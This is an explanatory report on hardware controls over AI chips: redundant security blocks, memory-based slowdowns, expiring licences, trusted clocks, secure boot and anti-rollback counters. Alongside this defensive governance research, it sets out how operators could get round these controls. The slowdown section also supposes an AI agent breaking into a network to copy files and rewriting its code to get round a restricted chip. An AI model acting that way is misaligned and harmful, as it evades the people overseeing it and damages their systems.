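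Each block also generates its own nonce, which has to leave the chip to reach the authoriser. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so that is roughly 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would send about 160 kilobytes. Either amount could worry the owner of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from outside networks. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so the owner would struggle to confirm that no secrets were leaving with them.

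#### Why many blocks are harder to defeat than one

Petrie argues that a chip with thousands of blocks favors the defender, because an attacker, who normally needs to succeed only once, has to succeed thousands of times without breaking the chip.

Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging anything 999 times out of 1,000. If the attacker must do this to all 1,000 blocks on a chip, the chance of success is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 10,000 blocks, it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

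The cost of an attack also rises with the number of blocks the attacker must alter. The main adversary Petrie considers has about $1 billion and wants to unlock 10,000 chips. Each chip has 10,000 blocks, so the budget is about $10 per block. If altering each block took a minute, one chip would take about a week, and 100 machines running continuously would need nearly two years to unlock all 10,000 chips. The same machines could unlock 20 chips in about a day and a half. The protection is therefore much stronger against large-scale unlocking, which is Petrie's stated target, than against a small group that wants to run one model.

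Petrie adds measures to make each alteration harder. The smallest features on current accelerators are finer than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. The security transistors would sit directly beside the logic they control, so trying to change them would risk destroying that logic. Each block could also keep several copies of its allowance, so that changing one would not be enough. The blocks could run their checks at random times, so that a single disturbance intended to make a circuit skip a step would not affect all of them.

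Petrie's introduction says an attacker must defeat every block, but the description of the design says the majority. The answer probably depends on where the blocks are. Chipmakers already sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off, so a GPU can be useful without all its parts. If each block controlled a single core, an attacker who defeated a tenth of the blocks might gain the use of a tenth of the chip. Placing the blocks on routes that all the cores share would come closer to requiring the attacker to defeat every one.

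Redundancy can also harm the legitimate owner. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that made it stop permanently, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such fault. Petrie expects the testing methods that chipmakers use for other components to control this risk.

#### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

The probabilities above assume that each block has to be defeated separately. An attacker who finds a flaw in the blocks' shared design, or steals the key that signs their licences, could defeat 10,000 blocks as easily as one. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on the same chip.

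One variant avoids random numbers, because random-number generators are a common weakness and hard to verify. Each block instead makes a nonce from its identity number and a counter stored in fuses, so the nonce never repeats. However, writing to the fuses takes a high voltage, probably from a source that several blocks share, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable that source.

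Another variant uses secret keys shared between the block and the authoriser instead of public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might be able to forge. The chip then contains secrets worth stealing, whereas the main design stores only public keys. Petrie would give each block a different secret, so that extracting one would not compromise the others.

The last variant uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, engineers store 10,000 secret bits in each block and give the authoriser a copy. To renew permission, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence has to contain the bits at those positions. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half of the secret. Someone who had recorded every licence would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the rest. With a one-second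 delay for each attempt, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities would take about a year.

A year is very little protection by cryptographic standards, since a well-chosen key should resist guessing indefinitely. But Petrie intends these blocks to work alongside the others. If someone learned to forge signatures, the chip would still have some gates that did not depend on signatures.

#### Enclosures as an alternative

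Another approach is to surround the chip with something that reacts to tampering. In one design O'Gara and colleagues discuss, the chip derives a secret key from the physical properties of its enclosure. Sensors monitor the enclosure while the chip runs, and delete the key and any decrypted data if they detect tampering. A more drastic design coats the chip's surface with a thin layer of reactive particles, which a stored electric charge would ignite. Sensors and triggers both need energy, so the researchers suggest investigating batteries and capacitors as backup power.

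An enclosure and embedded blocks could protect the same chip, and Petrie includes enclosures among the possible countermeasures. An attacker who got through the enclosure would still have to get past the blocks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers may also find weaknesses in the interfaces between components, and that the longer a chip is in use, the more time they have to look.

#### How far the design has got

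In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The same year, Petrie and Peter Drotos published a "Security Block Architecture" in a public code repository. Ma and Forzani cite it for the time needed to check a signature, which they expect to account for most of the delay between a command and its effect, and not as evidence of a working chip. WADJET's results come from real hardware, but they concern a much simpler gate that is not designed to resist physical attack.

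### Slowing the chip through its memory

In a study published in July 2026, Ma and Forzani of Princeton University looked for a way to slow language models by an adjustable amount while leaving other work mostly unaffected. They wanted an option between doing nothing and shutting down the whole chip.

Ma and Forzani simulated a GPU cycle by cycle, with settings based on NVIDIA's A100. They tested matrix multiplication and attention, which take up most of a language model's running time, in the sizes that three open models use. They restricted ten resources, cutting each to as little as an eighth of its normal level or, for delays, making them up to eight times longer. They then designed circuits for the four most promising restrictions.

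| Mechanism | What changes | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | The chip's large shared cache accepts new data in fewer places | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | Every request to that cache waits longer | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output rate | The cache returns data less often | 66% | 19% |
| Memory ports in each core | Fewer accesses to the core's own fast memory can happen at once | 63% | 17% |

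In prefill, the chip reuses the same data for many tokens, so a smaller cache forces it to fetch that data repeatedly from the slower main memory. It can do other arithmetic during a longer cache delay. Decode reuses little data and has little arithmetic to do while it waits, so a longer cache delay slows it more than a smaller cache does.

Real services can fall between these two cases. Ma and Forzani varied one dimension of the matrices, which grows with the number of tokens the chip processes together. The cache delay was effective at small sizes and the other three mechanisms at large ones, and the change came somewhere between 512 and 1,024. A controller that used only one mechanism could therefore lose much of its effect when a busy service changed its batch size. Using two would cover more cases. If two independent restrictions each halve performance, a quarter remains when both are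 applied. In the simulations, most pairs reduced performance less than they would have if their effects were independent, because both restrictions slowed the same part of the work, but a few reduced it more.

#### Speed, cost and side effects

The mechanisms take effect in well under a millisecond. The slowest is the reduction in cache size, because data already in the cache stays there until new data replaces it. Performance settled after about 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz. The paper gives this time as about 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long. The restriction on memory ports settled within about 5,000 cycles, or less than 4 microseconds. Detecting a threat would almost certainly take far longer than either.

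The circuits are also small. The largest needs 10,680 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, that comes to about 320,000 transistors, the equivalent of eight of Petrie's security blocks. But this count covers only the slowdown circuits. The chip would still need a way to verify the command, and Ma and Forzani suggest Petrie's blocks as one option.

Combining the two ideas would lose the main benefit of Petrie's design if a single circuit verified the command and then set the level for the whole chip, because an attacker would have only that circuit and its output to defeat. Ma and Forzani avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can alter the hardware. To resist a specialist laboratory, the chip would need many independent checks, each controlling part of the memory system.

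To measure the side effects, Ma and Forzani ran six other GPU programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache mechanisms slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language models. Restricting memory ports also had a much smaller effect on them, except on one physics simulation that also depends on that memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly every program.

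This selectivity depends on how programs use memory, not on their purpose, so a permitted tutoring service would slow down as much as a forbidden model with a similar design. The cache mechanisms also apply to the whole chip, so one customer's misconduct could slow every other customer's language model on it. The restriction on memory ports can apply to individual cores, which would suit a shared chip better.

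#### What the simulations leave open

Ma and Forzani did not test the mechanisms on a physical chip. The A100 dates from 2020, but they expect newer GPUs to respond similarly, though with different figures, because those GPUs rely on the same kinds of memory. Their estimates for complete models add up the simulated times of the main calculations and leave out the smaller steps in between.

The cache delay may be less effective on long contexts, because it slowed attention during decode much less than it slowed matrix multiplication. This hardly changed the totals when the stored context averaged about 2,000 tokens, since attention took little of the running time. But attention time grew in proportion to the context, and an agent working through a large body of documents could have a context many times longer. The cache delay would probably slow such an agent by less than 80%.

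An AI agent might also rewrite its own code to suit the restricted chip. Ma and Forzani argue that it would gain little, because the programs they tested already adjust how they divide up the work, and the restricted resource would remain the bottleneck. That is plausible, but they did not test code written specifically for a restricted chip.

### Whether slower means less capable

Ma and Forzani treat an AI system's capability as a product of the quality and speed of its output. On this view, an adversary with a restricted chip can either keep the same model and take longer, which gives others time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model to keep up its speed.

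An operator can also make up for a slowdown by adding chips. After an 80% cut, each chip does a fifth of its normal work, so five restricted chips match one unrestricted chip. Someone with 10 chips would need 40 more to recover the lost output, and someone with 10,000 would need 40,000 more. The larger purchase would be very expensive and hard to hide, while the smaller one might attract no attention. The operator would need somewhat more chips if each answer had to be split across them, because they would lose time exchanging results. The operator would need far fewer if chips without gates were available, since one of those could replace each restricted chip.

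Waiting out the slowdown is even easier. With an 80% cut in speed, an hour's work takes five hours and a week's work takes five weeks. At RAND's 1% of full speed, the hour becomes about four days and the week nearly two years. The model still performs the same calculations with the same weights, so the answer should be as good as at full speed. Someone who wants a model to find a flaw in a widely used program may be willing to wait five weeks.

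Slowing a model does make it less capable when it has a deadline. A model that could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it had to act can write only 2,000 if its speed is cut by 80%, and on difficult problems the shorter reasoning is likely to give worse results. Slowing the model can also help people who are trying to stop it. Suppose an AI agent needs one hour to break into a network and copy its files, and the defenders need three hours to notice and disconnect it. At full speed the agent succeeds, but after an 80% cut it needs five hours, so the defenders disconnect it before it finishes. If the defenders needed a week, the agent would succeed even at the slower speed.

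Switching to a weaker model, which Ma and Forzani describe as the intended effect, prevents the harm in question only if that harm requires the strongest models. Smaller models improve over time, so a restriction that rules out a dangerous capability this year may not do so later.

A partial slowdown suits cases where the authoriser has grounds for suspicion and somebody is ready to investigate. It would also put pressure on a commercial service, because customers would leave if each answer took five times as long. The same 80% cut in speed would mostly be an inconvenience to a patient adversary who needs a single result. To stop that adversary, the gate would have to halt computation completely, and keep it halted, on every chip the adversary could reach.

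## Lease expiry: permission that lapses unless renewed

A lease is permission to compute that ends after a set time or amount of use unless the authoriser renews it. Petrie's dead man's switch relies on this expiry to eventually stop the chip if no renewal arrives, whereas a remote "off" command works only if it reaches the chip.

Signing a shutdown command and sending it every minute would not make it reliable, because an offline or shielded chip receives nothing and the owner of a connected chip can discard every copy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off switch. The chip could be programmed to stop after going long enough without receiving a message, but that would effectively be a lease.

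A lease ends if the authoriser does nothing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest approving renewals automatically in ordinary times and refusing them when, for example, a chip has moved to a prohibited country. Renewal could also depend on the chip reporting its activity or location, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. A refusal doesn't take effect immediately, because the chip can still use up the permission it already has.

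### How a chip spends a licence

The licence in Petrie's 2024 firmware design is a small signed file with three fields: the ID of the chip it is for, the ID of the licence itself, and the number of clock cycles it allows. Once secure boot has finished, the firmware goes through these steps:

1. It looks for an unused licence in the chip's local memory.
2. It makes four checks. The chip ID in the licence must match the chip's own. The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number, for instance not a negative one. The signature must fit both the message and the authoriser's public key.
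3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its ID in secure memory and then adds the allowance to the chip's meter.
4. It reduces the meter as the chip uses clock cycles.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts the chip and returns to the first step. The chip stays halted if there is no valid licence.

The chip ID prevents one licence from running thousands of chips, and the licence ID prevents it from running one chip forever. The check on the allowance mainly guards against the authoriser's mistakes, because a genuine signature means the authoriser chose the number. Petrie puts the public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. The lease therefore depends on the manufacturer's signing key as well as the authoriser's.

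In the third step, the firmware records the ID before it adds the allowance. If the power fails between the two, an honest operator loses one licence. If the order were reversed, a failure could leave a spent licence unrecorded, and the chip would accept it again.

Petrie would keep the record in the kind of fuse-based counter that already protects firmware versions. Signing a record in ordinary memory would not be enough, because someone could restore an old copy, which also has a genuine signature.

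### Stockpiles and fuse bits

At 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of an A100, Petrie's example licence lasts about 8.2 days:

- 10^15 cycles ÷ 1.41 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 709,000 seconds
- 709,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 8.2 days

Three unused licences in storage would therefore delay a shutdown by about 25 days, on top of whatever remained of the licence in use.

An operator can build a much larger stockpile without forging anything. Suppose the authoriser grants enough licences for continuous running, about 44 per chip each year, and the operator secretly keeps half the chips switched off. After a year, each idle chip has enough unused licences to run for a year. Each licence works only on the chip it names, but the operator can move work to the idle chips. Petrie and Aarne warn of this kind of stockpiling and suggest requiring usage reports. In Petrie's version, the authoriser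 would issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its earlier ones.

The number of spare fuse bits limits how short a licence can be. If a chip has 100 spare bits and uses one per licence, each licence must cover about 18 days, or 2.2 × 10^15 cycles, for the bits to last five years (1,826 days). Three stockpiled licences of that size would delay a shutdown by about 55 days instead of 25.

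Even the 18-day figure holds only if the chip never restarts, because each restart wipes the current allowance, and replacing it takes another licence and another fuse bit. A chip that restarted every week would use all 100 bits in less than two years, however large its licences were, and could then accept no more licences. Preserving the allowance through a restart would need memory that the chip can rewrite but an outsider cannot.

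### A fresh nonce for each renewal

For chips without enough secure memory to keep a record of used licences, Petrie's 2024 design can use nonces instead, as the 2025 security blocks do. The chip requests permission at start-up and again each time it completes a set number of operations.

| | Licences numbered in advance | A fresh nonce for each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A permanent record of the highest licence ID used | Temporary storage for the current nonce, and a good source of random numbers |
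| Connectivity | One-way; licences can arrive in bulk | Two-way; a nonce goes out and a licence comes back |
| Replay of old licences | Fails as long as nobody can reset the record | Fails as long as nonces do not repeat |
| Stockpiling | Unused licences remain valid after the chip is switched off | Allowance can build up only while the chip stays on |
| Restart after a power cut | The chip can use a stored licence | The chip has to reach the authoriser |

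Neither method needs an internet connection. The owner of isolated chips could email the chips' ID numbers to the authoriser once, then bring the licences in on a drive. For frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licences can enter a data centre without any risk of secrets leaving by the same path. A diode works for licences numbered in advance but is not enough for the nonce method, because every nonce has to leave the data centre.

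Nonces make stockpiling harder but do not prevent it. An operator might request several renewals in a row and let the allowance build up on an idle chip. The authoriser could not refuse all early requests, because a chip that had just restarted might legitimately need another renewal. Capping the allowance a chip can hold would limit stockpiling.

The chance of a nonce repeating is even smaller than the 1 in 10^25 that Petrie's 2025 paper gives for 36 trillion earlier licences. The factors in the paper's own footnote multiply to only a tenth as many licences:

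- 1,000 blocks per chip × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences per block per day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10^12 licences
- 3.65 × 10^12 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-26

Petrie's total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses elsewhere in the paper to estimate their area. The correction favours the design, but it makes no practical difference. Even if an attacker could make a block produce a billion nonces a second, a match would take about three billion years on average.

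Both figures depend on the numbers being truly random. If a fault or interference limited a generator to a few thousand values, an old licence would soon work again. Petrie suggests combining the output of several random sources, so that an attacker would have to bias all of them.

### Expiry on a calendar date

Stockpiled licences would matter much less if each one also had an expiry date. *Resourced Authority* proposes a licence with both a compute budget and a time window, so that the chip halts when either runs out. Three licences that all ended on 1 March would be unusable on 2 March, even if the operator had barely used them.

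To enforce an expiry date, the chip has to know the current date, which an ordinary accelerator would get from the operator's computer. The operator could then extend the lease by a month by setting the clock back a month. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists evading credential expiry among the known results of manipulating time in trusted execution environments (TEEs). In a TEE such as Intel's SGX, the clock lies outside the protected region, so the operating system can alter the time that a protected program receives.

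Putting a counter inside the processor solves part of the problem. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses one to measure time since the last restart. But the most privileged firmware can set the counter to any value, and after a restart the count does not show how long the device was off. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, notes that Arm's TrustZone provides a secure counter and timer, but says that trusted timing services like these lack a secure way to synchronise with the outside world.

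Another approach is to get the time from a separate security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM's owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025). If the clock ran slow by that much, a 30-day licence would last more than 44 days, so the TPM's owner in a data centre under a lease has a reason to slow it down.

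Machines can also check one another's clocks. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposed a group of protected programs that keep time together and consult a remote time server when necessary. The 2025 security analysis found that a single compromised machine could distort its own clock and push the other machines' clocks far into the future. Under a calendar lease, that would make valid licences expire early. Bettinger and colleagues designed TriHaRd to resist such attacks. It limits drift to about 15 microseconds per second, or 1.3 seconds a day.

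That is far more accurate than a lease requires, but TriHaRd assumes that attackers control fewer than half the machines. An operator trying to keep using chips after their lease expires may control every machine, along with the connection to the time server.

*SvTPM* (2019) describes a feature that comes closer to what a lease needs, a protected real-time clock in some Intel processors. A program on an offline machine can use this clock to measure the time since an earlier reading. Each reading comes with a nonce, and the elapsed time is trustworthy only while the nonce stays the same. If an AI chip had a similar clock, a change of nonce would mean that an unknown amount of time had passed, and the chip would have to treat its lease as expired. A clock fault could therefore stop an honest operator's chip. The clock would also have to resist tampering, since the operator has physical access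 to the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues consider using authenticated satellite signals to locate chips. These signals could also supply the date, but receiving them would require an antenna, and a chip might need its own secure clock to detect a recording of an old signal.

None of this work provides a clock that keeps time offline, survives a loss of power and resists tampering by an owner with laboratory equipment. Aarne and Petrie still rely on an onboard clock to limit the life of flexHEG firmware.

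### Counting use instead of time

A meter that counts cycles or operations doesn't need the date and is less vulnerable to a slow clock. If an operator halves the speed of the clock that drives the chip, the lease lasts twice as long, but the chip does no more work in total. The authoriser gives up a fixed end date, because an unused licence will still be valid next year.

The choice of unit matters particularly for inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give each chip a budget of floating-point operations, but a chip's arithmetic circuits are often idle during decode. If they were busy 5% of the time, a budget meant to last 8.2 days at full speed would last 164 days, and the authoriser would have to wait months for the chip to stop. Counting cycles instead avoids this problem, because cycles pass whether or not the arithmetic circuits are busy.

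A meter that undercounts cycles also lengthens a lease. If it misses 10% of cycles, an 8.2-day lease lasts 9.1 days, which hardly matters. If it misses half, the lease lasts 16.4 days, and if it stops counting, the lease never ends. Detecting large errors therefore matters more than detecting small ones. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could measure, including energy, hours of operation and data transferred to memory. A chip that draws full power while its cycle count barely moves probably has a faulty or altered meter.

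Petrie's penalty for readings that disagree is the loss of the remaining allowance, which keeps an attacker from retrying freely. But a genuine fault would trigger the same penalty, and with the example licence an honest operator could lose up to 8.2 days of computing. The threshold for disagreement should therefore be generous, and it can be because small errors add so little time.

### How long a lease should last

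A longer lease lets honest operators keep running through longer outages, but it also gives dishonest operators more time to use a chip after they lose permission. The chip cannot tell these cases apart, because it receives no renewal whether the authoriser has refused to extend the lease or a cable has been cut.

The table assumes that each renewal restores the full lease, and that operators renew when half of it remains.

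| Length of lease | Outage that every chip survives | Time until a revoked chip stops | Renewals in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | about 3,650 |
| 8.2 days | 4.1 days | 4.1 to 8.2 days | about 445 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | about 120 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 45 to 90 days | about 40 |

Renewing a lease more often lets a chip tolerate longer outages without delaying revocation. If the operator renews an 8.2-day lease daily, the chip can keep running through any outage of up to 7.2 days, and a revoked chip still stops within 8.2 days. Daily renewal would need more than 1,800 fuse bits if each renewal used one, so nonces suit it better.

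Frequent renewal also puts a heavy load on the authoriser. At the two licences per block per day in Petrie's collision estimate, it would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. Its signing key would be in constant use instead of locked in a vault and brought out once a week, so the key would be more exposed to theft.

Petrie's proposal of several days is at the short end of the published suggestions. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest flexHEG firmware, so that fixes for faults reach every chip quickly, and perhaps three months once the firmware is stable. They would shorten the period again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

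A month may be short enough for introducing a new rule, but it is very slow in an emergency. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their system a "pause button". With the 8.2-day leases in the table, if an authoriser stopped all renewals on a Monday morning, the first chips would stop on Friday and the last on Tuesday of the following week. To pause chips within hours, an authoriser would need leases of less than a day, and every lawful operator would then depend on a nearly unbroken connection.

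### When the authoriser cannot be reached

A control fails closed if the chip eventually stops after losing contact with the authoriser, and fails open if the chip keeps running. Failing open would protect lawful users from every outage, but it has the same weakness as the "off" command.

If chips fail closed, a failure at the authoriser affects all its licensees at once, whereas an ordinary server fault affects one building. With 8.2-day leases and renewals spread evenly, no chip would stop during the first 4.1 days of an outage. Nearly half would have stopped after six days, and all of them after 8.2. Petrie also considers a permanent failure, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the signing key and no chip can renew again. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places.

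If several states had to approve each renewal, one could also refuse to sign and threaten the others with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips. They would let a majority, or some other fraction, extend the existing permission while negotiations continued. But a small group could then secretly extend old rules that everyone had agreed to replace. Ansari lists how to treat an unresponsive signatory as an open question for joint control of training runs, and it applies to renewals too.

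A hospital is the hard case for lease expiry. Suppose it has a server with eight AI chips running a model that picks out urgent scans for doctors to read first. If a storm cuts off the network for ten days and the chips have 8.2-day leases, they will stop before the connection returns, probably while the hospital is unusually busy.

The storm may well cut the power too, in which case the method of renewal matters more than the length of the lease. A server that renews with fresh nonces cannot resume work until it reaches the authoriser, even on the first day, but one that uses licences numbered in advance can restart from a stored licence. The hospital's emergency reserve is therefore a stockpile of licences, and anyone who stole the server would get it too. An extra 8.2 days of illicit use seems a tolerable risk for eight chips but would be much more serious for a cluster of 10,000.

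The authoriser could give hospitals longer leases, but front companies would then have a reason to pose as hospitals. It could also let expired chips run at 1% of their speed, as in RAND's scheme. That might be enough for a few scans overnight, but not for a busy emergency department.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective fallback, called a baseline ruleset, which allows certain work after a licence expires. An authority could sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as permanently safe to run. The hospital's server would then keep reading scans but could not run anything else. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities approved the most popular models this way, most inference chips might not need a current licence.

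Nobody could reliably withdraw the approval, even if a model that seemed harmless when the authority signed it turned out to be dangerous. The authority also could not force users to fix a flaw in the fallback rules. The chip would have to recognise the approved model, which is much harder than counting cycles. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very challenging to build into early versions.

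They also suggest treating chips in critical systems separately, so that a disagreement between states stops AI research but leaves deployed services running. This makes sense if the main danger is the development of more powerful models, but if it is inference, the exemption would cover the activity the lease is meant to control.

Some of the harm depends on how the authoriser uses its power. *Resourced Authority* recommends that a halt should begin a pause and a review with due process, not be an instant kill switch. A lease allows this because the authoriser can give notice that it will not renew, then hear an appeal while the remaining allowance runs down.

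Servers break, so a hospital already needs a way to work without any particular one. Failing closed therefore seems acceptable for the hospital in the example if it has one licence in reserve and someone can bring another on a storage drive before the reserve runs out. With nonces, the courier would need to make a round trip to collect the chips' requests and bring back the signed licences. A lease shorter than that trip would leave the hospital dependent on its network connection.

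## Secure boot and rollback: which firmware may run

A lease enforced by firmware doesn't work if the operator can install a version without the licence check. Secure boot is designed to prevent this. As the chip starts, each piece of code checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece before running it.

The first link in this chain, which engineers call the root of trust, has no earlier link to check it. Regenscheid (2017) explains in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that designers have to rely on the root of trust completely because nothing else on the device can detect its misbehaviour.

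### How an H100 starts

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together the H100's start-up from NVIDIA's patents, talks, forum posts and driver code. It has five steps:

1. When the power comes on, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) runs code from its boot ROM, read-only memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture.
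2. The boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware and starts it. Some boards also have a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the same firmware.
3. The host's driver tells the FSP where to find the next program, the First Mutable Code, and supplies its hash, its signature and a public key. The FSP checks these and starts the program on the GPU System Processor.
4. The First Mutable Code fetches, checks and starts that processor's main firmware, which manages the chip's resources. A licence check would probably sit here.
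5. The GPU System Processor checks and starts SEC2, a controller that decrypts data arriving in the chip's confidential computing mode.

A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so the FSP can check whether it has received exactly the program that NVIDIA signed.

The driver supplies the public key and runs on the operator's machine, so operators could sign their own firmware if the chip accepted any key it received. Regenscheid describes the usual defence, in which the device stores a hash of the right public key and rejects any key that does not match. NVIDIA burns such a hash into the fuses of its BlueField network processors, and the H100 presumably contains something equivalent.

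The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same approach for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and compares it with Ampere, the generation before. On Ampere chips such as the A100, the driver had to extract start-up code from the card's firmware and take two controllers through several stages. From the H100 onwards, the driver sends the FSP one message and waits for the reply, which gives the operator fewer steps to interfere with.

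Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that hardware then prevents anyone from modifying the firmware until the next reset, and conclude that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Gu and colleagues are more cautious, noting that secure boot cannot guarantee that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not revoked it. Both statements can be true because a signature shows where code came from but not whether it works.

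A signature on the code also does not protect the chip's settings. The Linux kernel documentation lists options, called knobs, that software can change through the FSP without installing new firmware. They include memory error correction and confidential computing mode. If a manufacturer made the licence check one of these options, an operator might switch it off, so the check has to be a fixed part of the signed code.

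### Open designs for the root of trust

Outsiders can inspect very little of this chain. Gu and colleagues could not observe the fifth step, which happens inside the chip, and assumed it resembles the others. NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on whether SEC2 or the FSP produces the chip's attestation report. These gaps matter little to a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but a foreign government that had to accept a gate on its chips would want to know much more.

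Two projects publish their designs instead. OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2019, began as a complete design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor. Ansari reports that the flexHEG proposals recommend designs like these for the guarantee processor.

Publishing the design lets rival states look for mistakes and backdoors before the boot ROM becomes permanent, but it does not show that a factory built what was published. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for such monitoring, and an open root of trust has the same problem. The chip's maker also still chooses the signing key, so two chips with identical, fully published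 circuits could accept firmware from different governments.

### Two opposite meanings of rollback

Engineers use "rollback" to mean recovery, in which a device returns to an approved earlier state after a fault or an attack. They also use it for the danger that a device will run older firmware with known weaknesses. Anti-rollback protection makes the device refuse that firmware.

Both appear in NIST's SP 800-193 guidelines. NIST published the final version in May 2018, a year after Regenscheid's draft. The guidelines cover all of a computer's firmware, including that of its graphics processors, and rest on three principles: protection, detection and recovery. Protection means that only authentic updates can change the firmware, detection that the device can detect corrupted firmware or important settings, and recovery that it can then restore them. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, from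 an open-source project on root-of-trust firmware, presents the same three principles.

The draft recommends protecting the backup copy separately from the running firmware, so that one attack does not corrupt both. Recovery can be automatic, which is faster when an attack hits many machines at once, or wait for an administrator, who may want to investigate first.

Recovery and anti-rollback conflict when the approved backup has a flaw. Suppose a chip runs firmware version 6 and keeps version 5 as a backup, and researchers then discover that version 5 accepts licences it should reject. If version 6 becomes corrupt, the chip recovers to version 5 and its gate no longer works. Regenscheid warns that restoring a vulnerable version may lead to an "attack/recovery cycle", in which the same attack succeeds again after each repair. For most companies this would be a nuisance caused by an outsider,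 but an operator under a lease might want version 5 back and so have a reason to trigger the recovery.

The draft requires the update mechanism to be able to block an unauthorised return to a weak firmware version, but only recommends that the recovery process protect against one.

NIST's assumptions about the owner fit a lease even less well. The draft usually lets the device's owner authorize updates. It also allows a design that lets an administrator physically at the machine install earlier firmware, even if the device otherwise forbids rollback. This helps a company rescue a broken server, though Regenscheid acknowledges that a rogue administrator could misuse it. On a chip with an execution gate, that administrator may be the adversary, so a manufacturer could follow NIST's guidelines and still leave a way around the lease.

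### The minimum-version counter

A minimum-version counter prevents rollback to older firmware. It stores the lowest version number the chip will accept, and it can only increase. Once it reaches 6, the chip will not run version 5, even though that version's signature is genuine. An operator cannot relabel version 5 as version 7, because the manufacturer's signature covers the version number.

The manufacturer can still return to older code. If version 6 crashes too often, the manufacturer can repair the flaw in version 5 and sign the result as version 7. The chip treats this as an update, even though most of the code comes from version 5.

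The harder decision is when to raise the counter. MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, compares two approaches. In the first, the boot ROM raises the counter automatically as soon as a newer version has loaded successfully. This immediately blocks the older version, so the owner cannot return to it if a fault appears an hour later. In the second, the counter is raised only after a management service sends a signed message confirming that the new version works. Until the message arrives, both the owner and an attacker can return the device to the old version. MITRE adds that someone who blocks the message could prevent the device from ever accepting the new firmware and starting work.

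An automatic counter suits a chip under a lease better than one raised by a message, because an operator who prefers the old version can block the message. With an automatic counter, the chip should copy the new version into its backup memory before it raises the counter. Otherwise, if the only acceptable copy were damaged, the chip could not start. The manual for one of NVIDIA's network switches lists both a setting for automatic background copying and a display of the firmware's minimum security version, so some data-centre equipment already has both features.

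The H100 seems to have the basic mechanism too. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's product brief, which lists rollback protection among the functions of the external security controller. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. The matrix does not specify whether a counter enforces this. An operator might want to go back if a new version has a fault. The same page recommends version 1.7.0 to some users because 1.6.0 could make a GPU lose its connection to the host during start-up. Operators who found a similar fault in 1.8.0 would have to wait for NVIDIA to release a fix.

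Raising the counter too far could disable every chip. If the newest firmware were version 7 and someone set the minimum to 900, no existing firmware would run. Each chip would stop working at its next restart, even with a valid licence, until the manufacturer signed a version 900. That remedy would not be available if the counter had already reached its maximum. MITRE warns that a forged update to the counter could leave a device inoperable.

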